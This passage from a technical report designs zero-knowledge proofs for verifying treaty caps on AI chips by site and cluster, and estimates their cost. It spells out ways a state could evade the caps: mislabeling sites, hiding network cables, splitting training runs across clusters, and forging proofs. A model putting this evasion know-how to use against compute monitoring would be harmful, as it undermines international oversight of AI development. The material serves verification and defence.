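Separate lists make the other limits harder to prove. The total cap needs a further proof that combines all the site sums, and a cluster that spans two sites over a fast link has rows in two lists. A single list is therefore better if the agreement has a cluster cap.

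### Checking site labels against coordinates

Both designs take the site labels as given, so a party could give the chips in one building two different codes and keep each half under a limit. If the agreement defines sites by distance, a circuit can catch this. The party commits to a second list, with the coordinates and site code of every building, and each chip row names its building. For any two buildings with different codes, the circuit checks that

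$$(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (y_1 - y_2)^2 \ge 5{,}000^2$$

with distances in meters. A list of 64 buildings has 2,016 pairs, so this adds little work.

The check also enforces the rule that a chain of close neighbors is one site. Each pair of close neighbors must share a code, so the whole chain has the same code and the circuit doesn't have to trace the chain. The coordinates could still be false, but an inspector can open a building's entry and compare the coordinates in it with a satellite receiver's reading at the building.

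### The monitoring threshold

A site above 25,000 H100-equivalents needs monitors. If *m<sub>s</sub>* is a hidden bit that is 1 for a monitored site, one range check covers both this rule and the site cap:

$$0 \le 25{,}000 + 65{,}000\, m_s - S_s$$

The limit is 25,000 without monitors and 90,000 with them. Site D has 25,770, so it passes with *m<sub>s</sub>* = 1 and would be 770 over the limit with *m<sub>s</sub>* = 0.

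The party mustn't be able to set the bit to 1 for a site without monitors. The monitoring body could sign a certificate for each site where its staff are present, and the party would put the certificates in the witness. The circuit checks each signature against the body's public key and allows *m<sub>s</sub>* = 1 only if the signature is valid. Sites without monitors get a dummy certificate, which fails the check and leaves the bit at 0, so the circuit runs the same equations for all 64 site codes.

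The certificate should give the site's coordinates so that the party can't use A's certificate for D. It should also expire shortly after the date of the declaration. Otherwise the party could expel the monitors and keep using their old certificate. Hiding the certificates is worthwhile only if the monitoring body doesn't tell the rival where its staff are. If the rival sends the monitors itself, the list of monitored sites can be a public input.

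The circuit uses the same bits to check the cap on all unmonitored sites together. It multiplies each site's sum by 1 − *m<sub>s</sub>* and adds the results.

### Limits on shares

Suppose no site outside certain countries may have more than 7% of the party's total, *T*. Division in a field doesn't give fractions (with 97 elements, 12 divided by 5 is 80), so the circuit multiplies instead, as for the 60% limit earlier, and range-checks the difference:

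$$0 \le 7\,T - 100\,S_s$$

If site B were in a restricted country, the difference would be 7 × 153,370 − 100 × 18,900 = −816,410, and the party couldn't produce a proof.

The share limit must use the same total, *T*, as the total-cap proof. Otherwise, a party that proved the two limits separately could use a larger *T* for the share limit, which would make every site's share look smaller. The simplest solution is a single circuit that calculates *T* once and uses it for both limits. If the agreement needs separate proofs, the party can publish a commitment to *T* and use that commitment in both.

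### A site with several owners

Companies often rent space in the same data center. Suppose three companies have 35,000, 30,000 and 28,000 H100-equivalents at one site. Each can prove that it is below the site cap of 90,000, but their combined total of 93,000 exceeds it.

If the agreement covers the company that runs the building, that company can list all the chips itself. It already knows roughly what its tenants have, based on their racks and power bills. Otherwise the owners have to combine their subtotals. Each could publish a Pedersen commitment to its subtotal, with a proof that the subtotal comes from its own committed record. Anyone can multiply the three commitments to get a commitment to the site's total. But to prove that this total is under the cap, someone has to know the total and the sum of the three random numbers in the commitments.

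The owners can work these out without revealing their own figures. Suppose their subtotals are 20, 30 and 25 in the field of 97 elements. Each owner splits its subtotal into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two.

| | Piece for owner 1 | Piece for owner 2 | Piece for owner 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 50 | 61 | 6 | 117, wraps to 20 |
| Owner 2 | 12 | 80 | 35 | 127, wraps to 30 |
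| Owner 3 | 90 | 3 | 29 | 122, wraps to 25 |
| Sum of pieces | 152, wraps to 55 | 144, wraps to 47 | 70 | 172, wraps to 75 |

Each owner announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 75, the site's total. No owner has seen enough pieces to work out another's subtotal, unless two of them share what they have seen.

With only two owners, each can work out the other's subtotal by subtracting its own from the total. To prevent this, they would need a more complicated joint computation that produces the range proof without showing either of them the total. A cruder solution is to divide the cap in advance. If each owner gets an allowance of 45,000, each can prove on its own that it stayed within that allowance, but neither can use the other's leftover allowance.

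The owners also need to use the same code for the site and the same declaration date. Publishing a commitment for a shared site reveals that the owner may have chips there. An owner can hide this by publishing a commitment for every shared site on a public list, with a subtotal of zero for sites where it has no chips.

### The largest cluster

The cluster cap uses the same circuit as the site cap, with cluster codes in place of site codes. The example party's cluster sums are 40,000 for A1, 45,500 for A2, 18,900 for B, 23,200 for C and 25,770 for D. If every sum is at most 50,000, the largest is too.

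Publishing the exact maximum takes one more constraint. The party announces *M* = 45,500 and proves that no cluster sum is above *M*. That alone would also be true of 49,000, so the circuit must check that at least one sum equals *M*:

$$\prod_c (M - K_c) = 0$$

A product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Here the factors are 5,500, 0, 26,600, 22,300 and 19,730, so the product is zero. If the party announced 49,000, every factor would be positive. Gu and colleagues find a maximum by sorting the values and taking the last one, which also works but needs another sorted list.

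An exact maximum can reveal the type and number of chips in the largest cluster, so the party can prove a range instead, such as "above 40,000 and at most 50,000". To prove the lower bound, it uses a one-hot selector to pick one cluster sum, then range-checks that this sum is above 40,000.

### Databases that already prove grouped sums

Database researchers have built and timed most of these checks on ordinary business data. *ZKSQL* (Li, Weng et al., 2023) compares two ways of proving query answers. The first follows every step of the computation in a circuit. The second lets the database owner sort and match the rows privately, then prove that the results have the right properties, as the chip circuit does. With 60,000 rows in the largest table, the slowest query took about 35 hours with the first method and about five minutes with the second.

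ZKSQL also hides the number of groups. The list of sums has as many rows as the original table, and all but one row per group are dummies. This kind of padding made two of the six test queries more than ten times slower, but it had little effect on a query that mainly grouped and added up rows. Empty slots slow the chip circuit in a similar way, though a few million slots at most is a modest amount of padding.

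Li and colleagues' proofs are interactive, so they convince only a verifier that takes part in the exchange. An agreement with many members would need proofs that anyone can check later, such as those PoneglyphDB produces. For a query that filters, groups and sorts the rows and calculates eight totals and averages, its proof is 8.6 KB long and takes 0.6 seconds to check.

Later systems handle graphs, which are lists of points and the links between them. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) describes one called ZKGraph. VerfGraph replaces several of ZKGraph's checks with ones that need less computation, and it uses a newer proof system. The times below are for producing a proof. Gu and colleagues measured the time in the first row, and Ma and colleagues measured the others on a different server.

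| System | Query | 60,000 rows | 240,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoneglyphDB | Totals and averages by group | 180 s | 683 s |
| ZKGraph | Search through a social network | 78 s | 330 s |
| VerfGraph | The same search | 1.7 s | 6.7 s |
| VerfGraph | Search, then counts by group | 2.5 s | 9.9 s |

Most of VerfGraph's advantage comes from its proof system. When Ma and colleagues ran their new checks on the older proof system, the search of 240,000 rows still took 182 seconds. All the times grow roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so the long chip record, with 2.1 million slots, would take about a minute and a half at VerfGraph's speed for grouped counts and 1.7 hours at PoneglyphDB's speed for grouped totals.

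These figures leave out Merkle tree hashing, because both systems commit to their tables in another way. All four systems assume that one owner has all the data, so none of them can be used for shared sites without changes.

### Showing that two clusters are separate

The hardest part of the cluster cap is showing that the labels are right, for example that A1 and A2 really are separate clusters.

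A circuit can compare the labels with a list of network links. The party commits to two more tables. One lists every machine and network switch with its cluster label. The other lists every link, with the devices at its two ends and its speed. For each link, the circuit looks up the labels at both ends, *c<sub>u</sub>* and *c<sub>v</sub>*, in the device table. Ma and colleagues use the same pair of lookups to check distances in a hidden graph. If *v* is the link's speed in gigabits per second, the limit is 100 and *f* is a hidden bit, the remaining constraints are

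$$0 \le 100 + 10{,}000\, f - v \qquad \text{and} \qquad f\,(c_u - c_v) = 0$$

A link faster than 100 satisfies the first constraint only if *f* is 1, in which case the second constraint forces the two labels to be equal. The party gains nothing by setting *f* to 1 for a slow link, since that only adds a condition. The 10,000 only has to be larger than any real link speed.

Take four switches at site A, with 1 and 2 in cluster A1 and 3 and 4 in A2.

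| Link | Speed | Labels at the ends | *f* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 400 | A1, A1 | 1 | Pass |
| 3 to 4 | 400 | A2, A2 | 1 | Pass |
| 2 to 3 | 90 | A1, A2 | 0 | Pass |

If the party replaces the last link with one of 400 gigabits per second, *f* has to be 1 and the labels differ, so the proof fails. If the party relabels switch 3 as A1, the same problem occurs at the link between 3 and 4. The party therefore has to give all four switches the same label, and the resulting cluster of 85,500 is over the cap.

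The circuit therefore enforces the transitive definition of a cluster without tracing paths through the network. It doesn't check whether two groups with no link between them share a label, because that mistake can only make a cluster look larger.

Two loopholes remain in the tables. If a switch appeared twice in the device table, once as A1 and once as A2, it could match the label at the other end of any link. The circuit prevents this with the same duplicate check it uses for serial numbers. The party could also label the machines correctly but mislabel the chips inside them, so each chip's row has to name its machine, and another lookup checks that the two cluster labels match.

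A large network with three layers of switches has about three links per chip, so the example party would list roughly 630,000 links, less than three times the size of Ma and colleagues' largest test. Each cable carries data both ways but needs only one row, because the check treats its two ends alike. In a test of one ZKGraph operation, handling each link as a single row cut the proving time from 21.7 seconds to 8.2.

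#### Many slow links

The fifty 90-gigabit links from the earlier example would each pass this check, so the circuit also adds up the speeds of all the links that leave each cluster, including its internet connections, and compares the total with a second limit. This is another grouped sum, in which a link between two clusters counts toward both totals.

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical limit of the same kind. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their outside connection can carry only the text a model receives and produces. The group could serve customers but not take part efficiently in a larger training run. They consider the method promising because it requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. The limit would have to leave room for legitimate traffic, which is much heavier for video than for text.

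### A cable that is not on the list

The link check is reliable only if the list is complete and accurate. If the party runs a fast cable between A1 and A2 but doesn't list it, the circuit receives the same numbers as if the cable didn't exist, and accepts them. Better cryptography can't fix this, because a proof only relates committed numbers to one another, and these satisfy every equation.

Showing that a link exists is easier than showing that it doesn't. A party can demonstrate a fast link between two machines by transferring a large file between them while an inspector watches. If the transfer fails, there may be no link, or the party may have temporarily switched it off.

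The party can make an undeclared cable easier to find by accounting for every network port. A public table would give the number of ports on each model of server and switch. The circuit counts the links listed for each device, adds the ports declared empty and checks that the total matches the table. Ma and colleagues suggest counting links per device, among other uses for their grouped counts. An undeclared cable between two listed devices would then have to use ports declared empty, so inspectors could concentrate on those ports and seal them. The party could still install undeclared network cards or an unlisted switch, which inspectors can find only by looking inside the machines.

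### Training across slow links

A training run could span more than one cluster even if the list of links is accurate. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange far less data.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which training on eight groups of chips ran at about the same speed when the groups were in different regions as when they were all in one place. Ordinary training across regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower, too slow to be usable.

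Published training runs over the internet are still much smaller than those for the largest models. Ansari cites startups that had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. By the spring of 2026, the largest published DiLoCo-type run was Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1/80 of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data, so slow connections were not a serious bottleneck at that size.

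*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that thresholds on cluster size would not by themselves stop a determined developer from splitting a large run across sites. The general conclusion seems sound, but the exact figures are uncertain. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and could keep a secret run going for up to two years.

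*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs split across a few data centers from decentralized runs on many scattered machines. The first kind is the greater concern for an agreement with limits like the example's. The example party could link its four declared sites over ordinary long-distance connections and use all 153,370 H100-equivalents for one job, about three times the cluster cap of 50,000. Even if the split wasted half of the computing power, the job would still have the equivalent of about 76,700, well over the cap. Every proof would pass, because no link would be fast enough for the clusters to count as one.

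The total cap is therefore the only one of the three that reliably limits the largest possible training run. A cluster cap makes such a run slower and more expensive, and a site cap limits what a party can do at one place, but negotiators shouldn't rely on either to prevent the training of a large model. The combined limit on unmonitored sites becomes more important because it restricts how much unmonitored computing power a party can pool. Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers, with around 5,000 chips each, and recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings.

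Rahman also favors a chip registry. Splitting a run wastes some computing power, so the developer needs extra chips, which a registry makes harder to obtain unnoticed. The other recommended measures are rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and limits on memory, though Rahman rates none of the four as more than moderately effective against a state. Rahman expects little from limiting internet speed or monitoring internet traffic. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's proposal, which applies to known sites where inspectors can examine the connections, whereas hidden sites could use ordinary broadband.

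Rahman proposes extending the 16-chip cluster threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman proposes this because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and memory determines how large a model a site can hold. The memory limit is easy to add to the proof as a second grouped sum in the circuit, with each chip's memory in place of its rating.

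The example's monitoring threshold, converted to memory, is 2 million GB, the amount in 25,000 H100s. Site B's 60,000 A100s have 4.8 million GB, at 80 GB each, and site C's 50,000 TPUs have 4.75 million GB, at 95 GB each. Both sites are below the threshold for computing power, but both would need monitors if the threshold were based on memory.

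## Choosing a proof system, testing the circuit and estimating the cost

Several families of proof system can turn the same circuit into a proof. They differ in speed and proof size, but rival states should care more about how much trust the setup requires and what a later break in the cryptography would expose.

### The main families

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) compares 18 systems on one desktop computer. One test proves knowledge of the 64-byte input to a SHA-256 hash, which takes 59,281 constraints (equations). Combining two hashes in a SHA-256 Merkle tree is the same calculation, so the results are a good guide for a chip record.

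| System | Proof size | Proving time | Checking time | Setup | Security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 164 bytes | 0.15 s | 1.4 ms | New for each circuit | Elliptic curves |
| PLONK | 552 bytes | 0.64 s | 2.0 ms | Shared by many circuits | Elliptic curves |
| Miden (virtual machine) | 71 KB | 0.51 s | 11 ms | None | Hash functions |
| RISC Zero (virtual machine) | 215 KB | 4.2 s | 45 ms | None | Hash functions |

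**Groth16** has the smallest proofs, but every new circuit needs a setup ceremony, and anyone who obtained the ceremony's secret could forge proofs. Adding a cap on memory would change the circuit and so require a new ceremony, but revising a rating would not.

**PLONK** needs only one ceremony for all circuits up to a certain size, and many versions include lookup arguments. Awan and Collomosse (2026) chose it for this reason in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, after testing three families of proof systems on a circuit with 73 constraints. PLONK's proofs were 768 bytes, compared with 256 for Groth16. Proving is also usually slower with PLONK than with Groth16. On one circuit in *ShadowPath* (2026), it took 25.6 seconds with PLONK and 2.1 seconds with Groth16.

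The choice of software can matter more than the choice of proof-system family. In the SHA-256 test, a PLONK proof took 0.64 seconds with the gnark library and 379 seconds with SnarkJS.

**Bulletproofs** need no setup, and their security rests on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. The proofs are small, but the time to check them grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. Awan and Collomosse needed about 1.5 seconds to check a proof for their 73 constraints, so Bulletproofs are a poor fit for a circuit large enough to rebuild a Merkle tree. They suit the simpler design with one Pedersen commitment per chip type, which needs only range proofs and no new circuit when a rating changes. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) reports that 12 range proofs of 16 bits each take up about 640 bytes in total.

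**STARKs** rely mainly on hash functions and need no setup, so a new circuit only has to be written and inspected, but their proofs are much larger. Measurements of their speed conflict. Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*, found that Groth16 produced proofs 68 times faster than a STARK system. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, compared more systems on six tasks and found that two STARK-based ones, Plonky3 and Winterfell, had the lowest proving times and memory use on eight processor cores. The two studies used different software and tasks, so neither result predicts the exact ratio for a chip circuit.

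**General virtual machines**, or zkVMs, prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. The parties could write the caps in a language such as Rust and change a rule by editing a few lines, but zkVMs are slower. In vreff's *zk-bench*, the same small Merkle tree check took 0.03 seconds in Groth16, 9.2 seconds in RISC Zero and 36.2 seconds in SP1, another zkVM. Much of that time can be fixed overhead, since SP1 took only 0.3 seconds longer to check two trees.

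A virtual machine also gives inspectors more code to trust. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines the risk that a compiler mistranslates the program, so that a valid proof covers a different calculation from the one in the source code. According to the *Report on proof systems for signature aggregation*, even Jolt, a virtual machine known for its simplicity, has about 25,000 lines of code.

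Much of this research aims at small proofs because blockchains charge for every byte. A treaty verifier that receives one proof a quarter can easily download 10 MB, so Groth16's main advantage, its small proofs, matters little here.

A more serious problem is that many "zero-knowledge" systems don't hide the witness. They prove that a calculation is correct, which is enough for a blockchain whose data is public, but their proofs could leak parts of a chip record. The *Benchmarks Report* (2026) finds that 7 of the 15 systems it covers lack zero knowledge. Developers may also postpone adding zero knowledge. The STARK prototype in *HFIPay* (2026), a design for private payments, doesn't yet add the random masking needed to hide the witness.

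### The cost of the example

Most of the work is hashing. Each row needs one hash for its own contents and, on average, about one more to join it to the tree. The short layout needs 127 hashes for its 64 slots, and the long layout needs 4,194,303 for its 2,097,152 slots.

Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, takes about 250 constraints per hash, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*. A row's type, count or serial number, site, cluster, date and status fit into one large field element, and the salt fills a second, so one Poseidon hash covers the row. The range checks, sorting and lookups add perhaps another 250 constraints per row. For the two layouts, this gives

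$$127 \times 250 + 64 \times 250 = 47{,}750$$

$$4{,}194{,}303 \times 250 + 2{,}097{,}152 \times 250 \approx 1.57 \text{ billion}$$

In the SHA-256 test, gnark's Groth16 handled 59,281 constraints in 0.1495 seconds, or about 397,000 per second. Its PLONK handled about 93,000 per second. At these rates, the short layout would take about 0.1 seconds with Groth16 and 0.5 seconds with PLONK.

Suppose a state has a national fleet of 5 million chips. A long record with 2<sup>23</sup> slots, or about 8.4 million, leaves room for growth. A short record with 4,096 slots would probably be enough for every combination of chip type and cluster.

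| Record | Hashes | Constraints with Poseidon | Groth16 | PLONK | Groth16 with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, short | 127 | 47,750 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 19 s |
| Example, long | 4.2 million | 1.57 billion | 1.1 hours | 4.7 hours | 7 days |
| National, short | 8,191 | 3.1 million | 8 s | 33 s | 20 minutes |
| National, long | 16.8 million | 6.3 billion | 4.4 hours | 19 hours | 29 days |

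The last column uses 59,281 constraints for each hash. All the times are for one desktop computer.

The figures for the long records are the least certain, because they extrapolate from a small circuit. The elliptic curve that most of this software uses limits one circuit to about 268 million constraints, so the example party would have to split its long record into eight parts and prove that the subtotals fit together. Larger circuits also take slightly more time per constraint. *Guppy* (2026) gives proving times for the Plonky2 system at five sizes, and each doubling of the circuit multiplied the time by 2.0 to 2.2. If Groth16's proving time grew 2.2-fold with each doubling, the example's estimate would rise from 1.1 hours to about 2.5 hours.

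STARKs could be much faster. The *Report on proof systems for signature aggregation* puts Plonky3 at almost 1 million hashes per second on a modern processor, using Poseidon2, a newer version of Poseidon. At that speed, hashing takes about 4 seconds for the example's long record and 17 seconds for the national one. The grouped sums would then take longer than the hashing. At VerfGraph's measured speed, they would take about a minute and a half for the example. Masking would add some time to both.

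The report also finds that general virtual machines are far slower than its target of at least 100,000 hashes per second. But a treaty proof doesn't need to be that fast. At 1,000 hashes per second, hashing the example's long record would take 70 minutes.

#### Manufacturers' signatures

Checking a manufacturer's signature for every chip could take far longer than proving the caps. In the *Benchmarks Report*, a PLONK-type system called Barretenberg, running on a computer with an Apple M1 chip, takes 1.14 seconds to prove that one ordinary digital signature is valid. The circuit has to run the same equations for empty slots, so the example's long record needs about 2.1 million signature checks. At that speed, they would take 28 days. The national record would take 111 days, longer than the quarter it covers.

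The manufacturer can avoid most of this by putting its chips in a Merkle tree and signing only the root. For a list of 16.8 million chips, the path from each chip to the root has 24 hashes, or 6,000 constraints with Poseidon. The example's 2.1 million slots would then need 12.6 billion constraints, which would take about 9 hours to prove with Groth16. Another option is a hash-based signature scheme. The *Report on proof systems for signature aggregation* gives an early speed of about 3,500 such signatures per second. At that speed, the example would take 10 minutes and the national record 40 minutes.

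#### Whether cost is an obstacle

The computing needed to prove the caps is manageable. Even the slowest entry in the table, which takes 29 days on one desktop, would take about a day if the state divided the record among 30 computers. The list of network links, padded to about a million rows, would increase the work for the example's long record by up to half.

Staff are likely to be the larger expense. Both sides need specialists who can write the circuit, inspect it and maintain the software for years, and neither can simply rely on the other's.

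### Hash functions for circuits

Proving the long record takes about 160 times less work with Poseidon than with SHA-256, but cryptographers have studied Poseidon for much less time. *BenX* (2026), which proposes a competing hash function, notes that recent algebraic attacks have made one standard way of estimating the security of such functions unreliable. Its design therefore assumes that an attacker can do the hardest-looking step without any computation.

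The parties don't need to take this risk for the quarterly proof, because the example's short record takes only 19 seconds with SHA-256. Adding China's SM3 would roughly double the time. For the yearly proof that the short and long records match, they could accept a week or two of computing, or use Poseidon with extra rounds of scrambling.

### How long the protection has to last

A proof has to resist forgery only while someone relies on it. If a rival received a valid proof in 2027 and kept a dated copy, a forgery method discovered in 2040 would not make the 2027 declaration false. The private data has to stay hidden much longer, because the location of a military site or the size of a state's early chip purchases could still be sensitive after decades, and the rival can store every proof until it finds a way to extract information from it.

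These two needs favor different families.

| Family | What might fail | Forgery after a break | Secrets in old proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Elliptic curves, or secrecy of the setup | Possible | Stay hidden |
| PLONK | Elliptic curves, or secrecy of the setup | Possible | Stay hidden if the prover added enough randomness |
| Bulletproofs | The difficulty of recovering exponents | Possible | Stay hidden |
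| STARKs | The hash function | Possible | Could leak |
| Virtual machines | The proof system they use | Possible | Depend on that system |

A large quantum computer could forge proofs in the first three families, because it could recover exponents. But it couldn't extract the witness from an old Groth16 proof. The prover mixes in fresh random numbers so that every valid witness could have produced the same proof with the same probability, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which one the prover used. A Pedersen commitment hides its number in the same way.

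By contrast, no known quantum attack makes forging a STARK proof practical if the hash output is long enough. But the proof contains hashes of values the prover never opened, and anyone who could reverse the hash function might recover enough of them to work out the witness.

The published root has this weakness whichever proof system the parties choose. A row in the short layout has about 1.2 billion (roughly 2<sup>30</sup>) possible values. With a 128-bit salt, there are about 2<sup>158</sup> combinations of row and salt and 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, so almost certainly only one combination produces a given row's hash. If the party later opens a neighboring row, it reveals the hidden row's hash, and someone who had broken SHA-256 could use that hash to recover the row. With 512-bit salts, every possible row would produce the same hash with some salt, so the hash alone would not be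 enough to identify the right row. The salts for the long record would take up about 134 MB, and the circuit would need at most one more hash per row.

Some of the extra procedures are more vulnerable than the proofs. When two owners compare serial numbers, for example, they raise values to secret powers. Anyone who recorded the comparison and later learned to recover exponents could work out an owner's secret power from a value before and after that owner raised it, then decode that owner's whole list. The owners should run this comparison on isolated computers and destroy the intermediate values.

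Encryption has the same problem. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) describes a system that adds up many participants' encrypted numbers and proves that each is within an agreed range. It would suit a data center with several owners, but anyone who later broke the encryption could read every owner's figure. Pedersen commitments would keep the figures hidden even then. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The warning applies to opened rows that a party sends to an inspector over an encrypted link, and to backups of the record.

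### Measuring the security of STARKs

Security in bits measures the work needed to forge a proof, so 128 bits means about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Six of the 15 systems in the *Benchmarks Report* provide only 96 to 100 bits. BN254, the elliptic curve most often used for Groth16, also provides only about 100 bits, though stronger, slower curves are available.

For many STARKs, even the advertised security level depended on unproven mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians disproved some of these in 2025, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025) warned that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* explains that some parameter settings are now known to be unsafe, and that whether others are safe depends on a hard open problem about error-correcting codes.

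A party can choose more conservative settings, but they make the proofs larger. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) set developers of Ethereum's virtual machines a target of 128 bits of provable security by December 2026, with proofs of at most 300 KiB. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has set up a public competition in which people direct AI agents to improve the provable bound, and a proof checker verifies each entry.

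In early 2026, only two systems in the *Benchmarks Report*, ProveKit and Ligetron, combined zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers. Their proofs range from about 400 KB to 12 MB, which is acceptable for a treaty.

### The December 2026 statement

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

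The statement names no algorithms and the companies are withholding their methods, so it doesn't show whether any of the proof systems above are affected. The assurance about NIST's standards doesn't automatically extend to proof systems, because those standards cover encryption and signatures.

The announcement does show that a few organizations can know about a weakness before everyone else does. A party that secretly knew how to forge proofs could exceed its caps while its declarations still passed. Quantum-resistant designs can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, researchers significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, with the help of an AI model.

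The best protection against forgery is to require two proofs of the same declaration from families that rest on different mathematics, such as a STARK and a PLONK proof, so that a forger would have to break both. The second proof adds little work, since the short record takes seconds to prove in either system. But a leak in either proof exposes the record, so both need properly tested masking. The agreement should also let the parties replace a proof system at short notice without renegotiating the caps.

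If the parties want only one system, a STARK with conservative settings and a circuit written for the caps is probably the best choice. It needs no setup ceremony that a rival might have corrupted, and long salts reduce its main weakness. PLONK is a reasonable alternative for a party that worries more about whether its data will still be secret in 2060 than about someone forging a proof today.

### Tests before accepting a circuit

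Both parties should try to cheat the circuit before either relies on it. They can use an invented record, such as the example party's, so neither has to reveal real data.

The tester must bypass the normal proving software, which calculates the witness correctly and may stop with an error if a count is negative, even when the circuit has no constraint against negative counts. A cheater would rewrite that software, so the tester should enter the false values directly into the witness, adjust everything that depends on them, and confirm that the resulting witness violates the circuit's constraints.

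| Case to reject | False entry | Check that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negative count | Cluster A1 has 50,000 H100s, and a spare row lists −10,000 more | 21-bit range check on the count |
| Rating paired with the wrong type | The B200s keep type 5 but have the H20's rating of 150 | Lookup or selector |
| Old table | The proof uses version 1 of the ratings after version 2 takes effect | The verifier's check with version 2's hash |
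| Duplicated serial number | Two rows of the long record have the serial number 1654823001127 | Range check on the difference, which is −1 |
| Row missing from the sorted list | An empty row replaces the B200s in the copy sorted by site | Comparison of the two lists' products |
| Site over its cap | Site A has 4,501 more H100s in a new cluster, for a total of 90,001 | Range check on the room under the site cap |
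| Linked groups labeled as separate clusters | A 400-gigabit link joins A1 and A2, which keep different labels | Both constraints on the link |

Each false entry should break only the rule under test. For example, the extra H100s at site A bring the party's total to 157,871, which is still below the total cap, and the new cluster is small, so if the proof fails, the site check must be the reason. If the entry also exceeded the total cap, the proof might fail for that reason, and the tester might not notice that the site check was missing.

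Some test cases need several versions. For the linked clusters, the tester should try both 0 and 1 for the hidden bit *f*, which marks a fast link. For the wrong rating, the tester should also try a selector with two bits set. The missing row needs repeated trials with different random numbers, because a circuit that used a fixed number could pass a single trial.

The old-table case tests the verifier's software more than the circuit, because the party can still produce a valid proof for version 1.

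An eighth case comes from the attack that Ramanan and colleagues designed their system to prevent. In their example, a participant proves that the number 34 is between 0 and 255 but submits an encryption of 100,000. A declaring party could likewise prove that a harmless record meets the caps, then attach that proof to a different record's root. The tester should supply a compliant record with the wrong published root and confirm that the proof fails. If the parties require two proof systems, both proofs must use the same root.

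The circuit must also accept lawful records, because rejecting one could make a lawful party look like a violator. With 4,500 extra H100s instead of 4,501, site A has exactly 90,000 H100-equivalents and should pass. An empty record, a record with every slot filled and a party exactly at its total cap should also pass.

Passing these tests doesn't rule out other faults. Binance's circuit would have rejected an ordinary negative balance but still had an unchecked price. Automated tools can try many more false witnesses than people can. *zkCraft* (2026) uses a language model to suggest changes that might expose a missing constraint. Each side should also independently write its own circuit from the same treaty text and compare the results on thousands of random records, since any difference means there is an error in a circuit or an ambiguity in the text.

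Once both sides accept a circuit, they should each record a hash of it and of the key the verifier uses to check proofs. Otherwise the proving party could pass the tests with one circuit and submit proofs from another. If the proofs use a virtual machine, both sides need to hash the compiled program and test that version, because a compiler error would not appear in the source code.

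## Checking the committed record against real facilities

A valid proof shows only that the rows committed in the published root are within the limits. The rows can still be false in three ways, each requiring a different inspection.

| False record | Example | Inspection that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip labeled as a weaker type | The row for a B200 lists an A100 | Draw rows at random and identify the chips they describe |
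| Chip placed at the wrong site or in the wrong cluster | The row for a chip at site D gives site C | Go to the place the row names, look up the rows of chips picked from the floor, and trace network cables |
| Chip left out | A chip has no row | Start from chips on the floor, sales records or a search for hidden sites |

Sampling rows from the record cannot reveal a chip that has no row, however many rows are sampled, so an agreement that relied only on row checks would encourage cheaters to leave chips out.

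### Drawing rows after the commitment

The verifier must choose which rows to check after the party has published its root, because a party that knew the choice in advance could fill in those rows accurately and falsify the rest. The procedure has five steps.

1. The party publishes the root.
2. Each side commits to a random number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum selects the rows, so neither side can steer the choice.
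3. The party opens the selected rows and no others, which the separate salts make possible. Each row gives the chip's type, serial number, site, cluster and machine.
4. Inspectors go to that machine within a day or two and compare the chip and its network links with the row.
5. They report any mismatch, and the party has to explain it.

Short notice gives a party less time to swap chips before an inspection. Suppose a party runs B200s in machines it has recorded as containing A100s, and keeps A100s with the recorded serial numbers in a warehouse. With two weeks' notice, it could install the right A100s wherever the inspectors were due.

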